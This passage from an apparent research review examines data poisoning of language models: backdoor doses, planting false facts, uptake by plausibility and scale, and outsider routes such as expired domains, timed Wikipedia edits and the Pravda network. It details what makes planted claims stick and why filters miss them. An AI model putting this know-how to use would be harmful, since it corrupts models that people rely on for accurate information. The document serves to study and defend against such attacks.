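where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $s$ is the similarity between the two kinds of task, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues use, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx 3\%$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 250 poisoned examples, however, no amount of clean data can raise $L$ above 14%. Clean data helps, but the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

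The effect depended on the trigger. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the model stopped answering in German in all nine settings. They also cite an earlier experiment without a trigger, in which the trait nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model. A false fact also has no trigger to set it apart, so true text about the same subject contradicts it instead of providing a useful contrast.

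This is only an analogy, because Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning, not pretraining. Some of their results don't fit well with the idea that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. Adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once an average batch contained less than one poisoned example, and poison in a pretraining corpus is nearly always at least that sparse. They also point to an attack on preference training that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned, even though it used a trigger.

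### Do larger models need fewer examples?

Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues give as a reason why dilution may not protect them. The same argument could apply to facts. If a 70-billion-parameter model can learn a false claim from far fewer repetitions than a 4-billion-parameter model, the attacker may not need to increase the number of articles in proportion to the size of the corpus.

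A larger model learns both true and false statements from fewer examples. If 0.1% of the text about a drug is false, a larger model should get closer to repeating the falsehood 0.1% of the time, but there is no obvious reason for it to exceed that rate. Learning from fewer examples should help the attacker most when the false claim is so rare that a smaller model would not have learned it at all.

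The closest evidence comes from the brand preferences in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The researchers set the poisoning rate rather than the amount of poison, but some of their models trained on similar amounts of poison at rates that differ by a factor of ten. The table compares these models. Token counts are calculated from model size, at 40 training tokens per parameter, and shifts are in percentage points.

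| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poisoning rate | Shift before SFT | Shift after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |
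| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |

Before SFT, the amount of poison predicts the shift fairly well. In three of the four pairs, the shifts differ by at most 2 points despite the tenfold difference in rate. In the second pair, the model with the higher rate shifted 4.8 points more. The last two pairs are less informative because their shifts are close to the apparent ceiling of about 20 points.

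This seems to support a fixed count for attacks other than backdoors, but the model trained at the lower rate is always about ten times larger. The larger model may have compensated for the lower rate by learning more from each exchange, so the table can't show what would happen if only the corpus grew. That compensation would still help an attacker, since large corpora and large models usually go together.

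The planted claims were also easy to plant, since a web corpus probably contains little text that directly compares brands such as Citroen and Renault. This makes $t$ small in the formula for $q$, so the claims may have behaved more like a trigger than a false statement about a common drug. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with a claim that the clean text contradicts many times.

After SFT, the amount of poison no longer predicts the result. The smaller model kept more of the planted preference in every pair, and the gap was largest in the third pair (7.4 points compared with 2.7). So even if a fixed amount of poison affects pretrained models of different sizes equally, its effect on the chatbots made from them may differ.

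### How poison affects quality on clean text

Other research on poisoning and scale concerns a different kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much worse a model predicts ordinary text when a share $\varepsilon$ of its training tokens is corrupted. They trained models similar to OLMo in matched pairs, one clean and one poisoned, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. Over the range they tested, it roughly followed a power law,

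$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $P$ is perplexity and the exponent $a$ was not a whole number. The exponent changed during training and was higher in larger models.

The theory addresses why $a$ isn't 2. Suppose training on clean data finds the parameters with the lowest loss. The loss curve is flat near a minimum, so moving the parameters by a small distance $d$ raises the loss by an amount proportional to $d^2$. If the poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, the damage should be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove this under general smoothness conditions, so a different exponent means at least one condition fails.

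They then calculate the exponent in a simplified model, where a few rare examples carry much of the useful information and the training procedure limits the influence of extreme examples. Raising the limit keeps more of the useful information but also gives the poison more influence. If the probability of an example larger than $u$ falls as $u^{-k}$, the best compromise gives an exponent of $k/(k+2)$ when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and $2-2/k$ when data is plentiful. With $k=3$, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so cutting the poison to a tenth leaves about 25% of the damage in the first case and 5% in the second. They hypothesize that the same mechanism operates in language models, and offer some numerical evidence for it.

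This theory describes poisoning as a share of the data, but it doesn't contradict the 250-document result. It concerns average quality on clean text, and the researchers used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. A successful backdoor barely affects this average because it leaves the model's ordinary output unchanged. One false claim about a drug would barely affect it either. The exponents therefore can't be used to calculate how many documents an attacker needs for a backdoor or a false fact.

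### The 250-document result in a health-care review

The fixed count already appears in the medical literature as a claim about clinical systems. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) write that studies have shown attackers can plant backdoors in health-care AI with 100 to 500 samples, whatever the size of the dataset. They cite five works for this, including the study by Souly and colleagues, but that study included no clinical task, and 100 documents failed to poison any of its pretrained models.

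One row in the review's evidence summary covers language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, attacked with 250 to 500 poisoned samples, and lists the application as "Clinical documentation and diagnosis". These are the model sizes and successful doses from the gibberish experiment, but the row cites a 2023 paper on instruction tuning as their source. It also gives a dataset size of 1 million to 100 million tokens, although the smallest corpus in the gibberish experiment had 6 billion. Another column lists the results as coming from standard language datasets in a laboratory, and Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't attack any working health-care system. But a reader who looks only at the application column would conclude that somebody had tested clinical documentation.

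The error matters because the trigger for a medical backdoor may also appear in clean data. The review opens with a hypothetical X-ray or CT system that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups after an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a million. The trigger would be the patient's demographic group. Suppose the group makes up 10% of the images and 1% of its images show cancer. There are then 1,000 correctly labelled cancer images from the group, and the 250 false ones bring the false share to 20%. In a dataset ten times larger, the share falls to 2.4%. Although an attack like this is technically a backdoor, it could depend on the amount of clean data just as a false claim about a well-known drug does.

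## Which false claims does a model take up, and how far do they spread?

Two false claims that make up the same share of a corpus can have different effects. A model may repeat one and not the other, or repeat a claim only when asked about it directly. Most experiments that compare claims use continued pretraining or fine-tuning to add them to a model that has already learned a great deal. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how a model changes an answer than of how it first learns one.

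### How a model learns a fact from repeated exposure

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learned individual facts. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus" government on Mars, into the training data. They compared passages that appeared once, ten times word for word, and ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between appearances. During training, they measured the log probability that the model gave to phrases completing a fact from the passage.

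Each appearance raised the log probability at once, and the gain then faded as the model trained on other text. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, the fading roughly followed

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

A model forgets as much between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 100 and 200. Its knowledge of a fact builds up when new gains arrive before the old ones have disappeared.

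Exact repeats raised the log probability more than paraphrases at first, but their gains faded faster. After 2,000 steps, the gains were similar. At the middle of the three pretraining stages that Chang and colleagues tested, the forgetting rate $a$ for sentences taken from the passages was 0.25 after exact repeats and 0.21 after paraphrases. This advantage of paraphrasing was modest, and at the latest stage, facts that combined several sentences faded faster after paraphrases (0.19 compared with 0.16).

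The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, which supports the idea that bigger models need fewer examples to learn a fact. But a model already pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion.

Chang and colleagues suggest that if a fact appears too rarely, the model loses what it gained from each appearance before the next one, and never learns the fact however long it trains. They inferred this limit on the gap between appearances by extending their forgetting curves. If the limit exists, a fixed number of false articles would eventually stop working as the corpus grows. In the vaccine test by Alber and colleagues, the 2,000 articles appeared about once every 50 training steps. In a corpus ten times as large, with the same batch size, they would appear about once every 500. The gibberish backdoor worked even when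 its documents were about a billion tokens apart, so the limit can't be very short for all kinds of content.

These passages were also unusually easy to learn in that no true text contradicted them, since nothing else in the corpus mentions the Zorgon-Calidus government.

### When true and false statements compete

The *Layer of Truth* experiments continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest (the cheetah, or in the false version the tiger). The texts presented each fact in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries. In different runs, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts gave the false answer, and any others gave the true one.

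Like Zhang and colleagues, they compared the probabilities of a true and a false answer, and called the more probable one the model's "belief". They also had the models write answers, and counted those that matched neither version as ambiguous. The last column of the table below is based on an assumed ambiguity rate of 30% throughout, since most reported rates were between 25% and 35%.

| Texts giving the false answer | False answers | False share of unambiguous answers |
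|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | about 39–47% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to 64% | about 79–91% |

The last column is close to the first, as one would expect if a model repeats an error as often as the training text does. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for ratios from 50% upwards, but its detailed results show this only at 90% and 100%. The abrupt flips the paper describes happened over training time. The models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches and then changed quickly.

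These percentages are not comparable with the 0.001% in the vaccine test, because every text in this small corpus was about one of the 52 facts. A ratio of 10% here means a tenth of the text *on the subject* was false. The comparable figure for the vaccine test was perhaps 0.1% to 1%, so even the lowest ratio here was at least ten times as high.

When all the texts were false, the change became visible after about 1,000 steps. With four texts per step, that is only about 77 texts per fact if each fact appeared equally often.

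The researchers used the logit lens to find where in the network the change occurs. This method converts the intermediate result at each of a model's layers into next-token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the model with 3 billion parameters, the false answer overtook the true one mainly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network. At the last layer, the true answer's score minus the false answer's averaged about −7.3 with entirely false text and −1.5 with half false text, but remained positive with 10% false text.

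The researchers also copied intermediate results from a clean model into the poisoned one. This worked best in late layers, where it restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. But late layers are closest to the output, so copying their results carries over much of the clean model's finished answer, even if the poisoning first took effect in earlier layers. The result is therefore weak evidence that the false fact is stored in late layers.

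The planted answers carried over to some other wordings of the questions. A model that had learned to call a hockey puck a ball also did so when answering a direct question and a true-or-false question, but requests for a yes or no or for structured data often produced malformed answers. Correct answers also became less common on questions that a native speaker had translated into Russian, but there the models more often gave unclear answers instead of the planted one. A model could also defend a planted answer, for example by explaining that helium has four protons. Later in training, these explanations broke down into repetition, which suggests that so much training on 52 facts had damaged the models more generally.

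The benchmark results are harder to interpret. Scores on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, fell much more than in a model trained on clean data. But the 7-billion-parameter model became far better at formal logic when 10% of its training texts were false, a level at which it rarely gave the planted answers. Learning false claims about animals and hockey can't easily explain the improvement, so something else in the training data or the test may have affected both scores.

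### Claims that conflict with other knowledge

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether plausible claims are easier to plant. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model describe a world in which the claim was true, then write 40,000 documents set in that world, each about 500 tokens long on average. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chatbot, on one claim's documents at a time, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

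Some of the false claims were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Others were believable accounts of earlier events, or technical errors that only an expert would notice, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The least plausible claims contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

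The researchers tested each claim in several ways:

- They asked about its consequences, or gave the model a task that depended on it. A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven.
- They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and asked it to answer from first principles.
- They had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

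Models treated most of the planted claims as true in all three kinds of test, but whether they did so for the least plausible claims depended on the question. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it.

On most tests, the probability the model gave to the false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in uptake between claims. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility, on a scale of one to ten, was a much weaker predictor.

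Models also took up a false claim more often when they were trained on more documents asserting it. Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the planted claim usually began to appear in the model's answers between 2,000 and 10,000. By 10,000, the more plausible claims came up reliably in answers to direct questions, while the least plausible ones still came up more often as documents were added. For one implausible claim, the rate of false answers was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000. Such repetition didn't lower the rate for the more plausible claims.

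The range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents can't be compared directly with the 77 short texts in *Layer of Truth*, because the conditions were very different. Half of the fine-tuning data here was unrelated web text, the model was a finished chatbot ten times the size of the largest Qwen2.5 model, and an external judge graded its written answers. These numbers depend on the model, the training and the test, so none of them can be taken as the number of documents needed to plant a fact in pretraining.

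The two studies also seem to disagree about which facts are hardest to change. In *Layer of Truth*, concrete facts that come up often shifted the most, and specialised or time-specific ones shifted less. A possible explanation is that a familiar fact can still have few connections to other facts. Calling a hockey puck a ball would contradict little else the model has learned, whereas an inverse cube law of gravity would contradict almost everything it has learned about planets, tides and satellites. Neither study tested this explanation.

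### A result about documents per fact that is easy to misread

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, also varied the number of documents. They wanted a single model that would accept any fact placed in a special field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in that field. They then tested the model on 80 other false facts, placing each one in the field, so their results don't measure how well a model learns the facts in its training documents.

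They counted a response only if it treated the fact as true without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. The original model did this 8% of the time. The rate was 21% after training with one document per fact, 21% with ten, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. (The paper's text gives the 8% as the result for one document, but its table shows that it belongs to the original model.)

The first document for each fact produced more than half of the total increase. This makes sense if the model was learning a general habit of treating the field as true, because most of 500 documents on one fact would add little to that habit. Adding facts raised the rate more than adding documents about each fact did. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. These rates don't apply to an attacker who plants text on the web, who can't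 count on users putting the false claim in their prompts.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

A model that gives a false answer when asked directly may not use it elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game played on a board of eight city cards, which include a country's real capital and the false one from the training data. A fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each card has its own pattern of seven answers, and the program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ on four questions, so one wrong answer can't change the choice. The false capital beats the true one only if the model's answers favour it on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if a tie-break also favours it.

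The researchers further trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, and matching models on 1,000 true ones. The table gives percentages, and where there are two figures, the first is for the model trained on true statements.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Picks false capital in game | Picks true capital in game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
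| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

All the models nearly always preferred the false capital on direct questions, but they rarely chose it in the game. The program corrects errors, which explains part of the gap but can't explain most of it. On a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. The direct questions looked like the training sentences ("The capital of France is …"), while the game's questions did not. So the experiment shows that a false fact transfers poorly to a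 new kind of question. Whether a question resembles the training sentences may matter more than whether it leads to a decision.

Looking only for the planted error also misses some of the damage. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. The other errors may occur because some of the model's answers point to the true capital and others to the false one, and together they can match a third city best.

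False training can also change a model's choices on other tasks even when the model passes the direct test. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. At the smallest size, however, these countries accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training switched the model's choice from the correct answer to the planted one.

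The direct test was so sensitive to the dose because of the mix of true and false statements in the corpus. The training data for these two models also contained 465 true statements about each country, so 52% of the statements were false with 500 false ones and 68% with 1,000. A model that copied these frequencies would give the two capitals almost equal probabilities at the lower dose and clearly favour the false one at the higher dose. In a test that records only which answer ranks higher, the false capital would then rank higher about half the time at the lower dose and every time at the higher dose, much as Tian and Rizoiu found. In the smallest model at the lower dose, the two capitals did end up with nearly equal probabilities, whether or not the model passed.

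In another experiment, the researchers replaced the true statements with false ones and later trained the models on the true facts again. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below guessing. Clean models with the same extra training scored 88.4%. The corrected models said yes to about half the questions, whether the right answer was yes or no. They rarely chose the planted capital, so they hadn't kept a hidden false belief. Most of this damage didn't occur when the original false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web.

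### The story without the number

Tian and Rizoiu also looked at what a model retains from real misinformation, using the Facebook posts about more than 180 arson arrests during the Australian bushfires. They trained a small Qwen model on 100 such passages, which made up 1.76% of a short run of 256,000 tokens. They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after neutral training and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, and one put the number of people arrested at 13.

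To separate the effect of the number from that of the story, the researchers wrote passages that used either the correct number, 24, or the false one, 183, and described people as either charged or arrested. Passages that used "arrests" led to false arrest claims in 58% of answers with the correct number and 67% with the false one. Passages that used "charged" led to none with either number. A check for only the number 183 would therefore miss most of the effect.

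The number did affect a separate test, which asked how many people police had charged and checked whether the answer was above 50 or 100. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, the models almost stopped answering 183, yet wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Tian and Rizoiu interpret this as the model retaining the information that the number was large. But wrong results also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68. The difference between the two conditions shrank from 23 to 18, so exposure to the false claim explains why the errors were common but not why they increased.

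These results come from one family of claims and three training runs per condition. The arrest claim appeared in five, two and eight of 12 answers in those runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for this claim.

### Effects on unrelated subjects

A newly learned text can also change answers that have no logical connection with it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 texts, one at a time. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for polluted water, sand and human skin. The researchers call this priming, and measure it as

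$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{unrelated prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{unrelated prompt})}\right],$$

the average factor by which the keyword becomes more probable in prompts on the same theme, here colours.

Priming was strong when the model had assigned the keyword a probability below about 0.1% in its text, and weak when the probability had been higher. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The effect also appeared on other themes, such as countries or jobs, but was much weaker. Improbable claims therefore seem harder for a developer to plant firmly, and trying to plant them seems to disturb more of the model's other answers.

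Fine-tuning on one false claim can have similar side effects. Before Slocum and colleagues added ordinary web pages to their training data, their models sometimes brought up the planted claim in distantly related conversations. One model, trained on false claims about the ALS drug Relyvrio, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in health policy. Sutradhar and Roger report that models fine-tuned on documents about a single false claim also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones.

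Training on wrong medical information can lower scores well beyond its subject, as it did in the fever experiment by Xie and colleagues. But the training itself can lower scores, as it did with the false capitals. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about the spleen, it lost 8 points on the full MMLU exam and 15.6 points on the anatomy questions. Training on true statements about the spleen lowered the overall score almost as much, and the two overall scores differed by only 0.2 points.

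Larger changes in behaviour are possible. Sutradhar and Roger cite experiments by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject made models behave badly in general. There are several reasons not to expect the same from trace amounts of false text in pretraining:

- Fine-tuning concentrates the new text. Sun and colleagues put their text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight, so it made up an eighth of the data during that time. At a rate of 0.001%, most pretraining batches contain no false text at all.
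- Ordinary text counteracts the spread. When Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of web text, their models mentioned the planted claim less often in unrelated conversations, while the claim itself stayed. Pretraining at 0.001% involves about 100,000 times as much other text as false text.
- Fine-tuning usually comes last, whereas a model that meets a false claim in pretraining goes on to train on other pages and then learns to be an assistant.

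The main evidence that false claims spread beyond their targets is the harm on untargeted medical concepts in Alber's first experiment, but that experiment used much more than trace amounts of false data.

### What makes a claim easier to plant?

The best-supported predictors of uptake are the amount of competing text and the probability the model initially gave the claim, but most of the evidence comes from models that had already learned the true answer. The way an attacker presents the claim also matters. Slocum and colleagues started with documents that contradicted one another, stated the claim vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and the claim more explicit greatly increased uptake, while making the documents look more realistic helped much less.

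Apparent authority made almost no difference. Results were similar whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none, although earlier research had suggested that models learn to trust documents that look reliable. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered uptake on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. If the same holds in pretraining, imitating a medical journal may do more to get false claims past a developer's filters than to make the model adopt them.

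Variety in the training documents mainly affects how widely a model applies a claim. Slocum and colleagues changed the number of different instructions used to generate the documents while keeping the total at 40,000. This had little effect on how the models answered direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at using the claim in other tasks and in estimates several steps removed from it. The training sentences in the capital-city game used only five templates, which may be one reason the false capitals rarely influenced the choice of card.

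Other suggested properties are still conjecture. The bushfire results suggest that a false relationship between events lasts longer than a false number, but they come from one story in one small model. None of these experiments tested whether false claims are easier to plant when the pretraining corpus contains little about their subject. Testing that would require varying the amount of text about the subject while keeping the false text the same.

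Plausibility may also matter differently when a model trains from scratch. A finished chatbot is less likely to take up an inverse cube law because it has already learned physics, but a model with random parameters has no knowledge that conflicts with any claim. False documents that come early in training therefore don't have to overcome prior knowledge, though the model has more training left in which to forget them.

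## Could an outsider get enough false text into a real training set?

Most of these researchers put false text directly into the training data, but an outsider would have to get it there through the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses in how people collected training data at the time.

### Web addresses that change owner

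Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because the maintainers can't afford to store the images or don't have the right to distribute them. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, which may have changed since the maintainer compiled the list. If a site's owner lets the domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses.

Carlini and colleagues found this weakness in all ten image datasets they examined. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of them for less than $60 a year. Some of the domains in COYO-700M had already expired on the day of its release, because compiling it had taken nearly a year. The researchers bought a few expired domains from each list, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also searched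 two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them, and found only a domain speculator showing advertisements.

Maintainers have since fixed part of the problem. Six datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that no longer matches if the image changes, and the most popular download program can check it. But the check rejects images with harmless changes too. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

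This weakness matters less for text. A corpus such as Dolma contains the text itself, so buying a domain can't change the copies that developers already have. Pages on the purchased domain could only affect a later crawl, like any other page the attacker owns.

### Edits caught in a Wikipedia snapshot

The other weakness does apply to text. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and developers train on those instead of collecting the live pages. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot is taken before they do, the false edit stays in that copy permanently. The snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed an edit to be included.

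Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits and reversions, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits would make it into a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. They consider this estimate conservative.

Zhang and colleagues used this number to argue that their main poisoning rate, 0.1%, was practical. They multiplied 6.5% by 4.3%, their figure for Wikipedia's share of the OLMo training data, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone.

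The 4.3% appears to be a mistake. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, list 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, in a corpus of 3,059 billion. Zhang and colleagues probably misread the billions as a percentage. *OLMo* (2024), the paper about the models, gives 3.7 billion tokens with a different tokenizer, so the figure of 4.3% doesn't come from there either. With the correct share, the result is

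$$0.065 \times \frac{4.3}{3{,}059} \approx 0.009\%,$$

about a thirtieth of what Zhang and colleagues calculated, and less than a tenth of the rate they wanted to justify.

Wikipedia's share differs between corpora. Version 1.7 of Dolma counts each Wikipedia article twice and is smaller overall, according to its description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Carlini and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of The Pile at 1.5%.

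| Corpus | Wikipedia's share | 6.5% of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.6 | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| Dolma 1.7 | 0.43% | 0.03% |
| The Pile | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Even these results overestimate what a realistic attack could achieve. The 6.5% is the chance that one edit succeeds, so an attacker would have to try to edit every article to alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. A snapshot takes about a day and Dolma's Wikipedia portion has 6.2 million documents, so the attacker would have to make about 70 edits per second. Carlini and colleagues expect Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to prevent anything on this scale.

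The estimate is also for articles, but Zhang and colleagues applied it to tokens. This is correct only if the attacker replaces each article's entire text, which editors would quickly notice. The documents average about 700 tokens. If each successful edit changed 70 tokens, the poison would make up about 0.0009% of Dolma 1.6, even if the attacker attempted all 6.2 million edits.

On the other hand, an attacker could try again after editors revert the first edit, and other websites might copy the false text. An edit that gets into one snapshot can also end up in several corpora. For example, Dolma 1.7 reuses the Wikipedia text from version 1.6. Some other languages are easier to attack than English, mainly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots. The estimates for these languages range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

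An attacker planting one claim doesn't need to alter all of Wikipedia, but few subjects have thousands of articles to edit. The vaccine test by Alber and colleagues used 2,000 entirely false articles, more than Wikipedia alone could easily supply, so the attacker would need the rest of the web too.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before Carlini and colleagues published their paper. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until editors have had time to correct it, but they don't report that Wikipedia adopted either change. Neither change would help against a plausible falsehood that no editor notices.

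### How much of The Pile could an outsider write?

In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues sorted the 22 parts of The Pile by whether outsiders could add misinformation if somebody collected the same data again today. They counted 15 parts as "stable" because people checked what went into them, for example through peer review or government vetting. The 7 "vulnerable" parts included Common Crawl web pages, the code site GitHub, Stack Exchange and YouTube subtitles.

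Alber and colleagues found that 27.4% of the mentions of medical concepts were in vulnerable parts of the training data they examined, meaning parts where an outsider could add text. This figure doesn't measure how much of the existing text is false, or how hard it would be to add enough false text to change a model.

They counted Wikipedia as stable because of its reputation for strong moderation. But they also cite Carlini's timed edits, and concede that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed. Those are the articles that someone planting a claim about an obscure drug would choose. Some of the other stable sources are doubtful too:

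- One is a collection of self-published books.
- Another consists of chat logs from Ubuntu software developers.
- The moderators of the preprint site arXiv screen for offensive language, unscientific content and plagiarism, which doesn't establish that a paper is correct.

Reclassifying these sources would raise the 27.4% figure, but not above half, because most of the medical mentions came from PubMed. Peer review sometimes fails, but it is harder for an outsider to get thousands of invented articles into PubMed than onto a website.

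The Pile is a poor guide to newer corpora in this respect. Common Crawl, GitHub and Reddit would all be vulnerable by the same standard, and they supply about 97% of Dolma's tokens, while academic papers supply only 2.3%. The vulnerable share of Dolma's *medical* text is probably lower than 97%, since papers discuss medicine more than the average web page does, but it should be well above the figure for The Pile.

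### Why filters let fluent falsehoods through

Developers discard most of what they collect. Soldaini and colleagues began with 175 terabytes of web data and had 28 left after selecting English pages and removing paragraphs repeated across many pages, such as menus. They then applied further filters, but none of the filters checks whether a statement is true.

A filter for duplicates would remove many copies of one false article, but a language model can write thousands of differently worded articles that make the same claim, as GPT-3.5 did for Alber and colleagues. Dolma's toxicity filters remove sentences that resemble hate speech or sexual content, and a polite article recommending the wrong dose of a drug contains neither. Dolma's quality filters remove text that doesn't look like prose, such as paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. Soldaini and colleagues, who built Dolma, say that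 "quality" is a misleading name for what such filters select.

Some developers also filter by perplexity, keeping text that a language model finds easy to predict. Suppose a 600-token article contains one false word. The model gives this word a probability of 0.001%, but would have given the true word 10%. The loss at that word rises by $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. Averaged over the article, this is 0.015 per token, so perplexity rises by about 1.5%. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have a perplexity of at least 50,000. A perplexity filter could therefore remove gibberish easily, but the false word would barely change the article's score.

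Zhang and colleagues expect their planted beliefs to pass most filters for similar reasons, but perplexity filters might catch the gibberish, and toxicity filters might catch some of the harmful chats. Filters usually judge a whole document, so a short stretch of gibberish on an otherwise normal page may still get through. Filtering also depends on the source. The OLMo developers, for example, didn't apply their toxicity filter to Wikipedia.

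In the comment-section test in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the filters kept 5.5% of the extracted pages with planted claims, compared with 7.2% of those with the original comments. The filters therefore removed most pages for reasons that had little to do with the planted claim.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected large-scale attempt to get false text into training data is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about an open multilingual model, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

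In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The group reasoned, as the AI Incident Database quotes it, that a larger set of pro-Russian narratives is more likely to be "integrated into an LLM".

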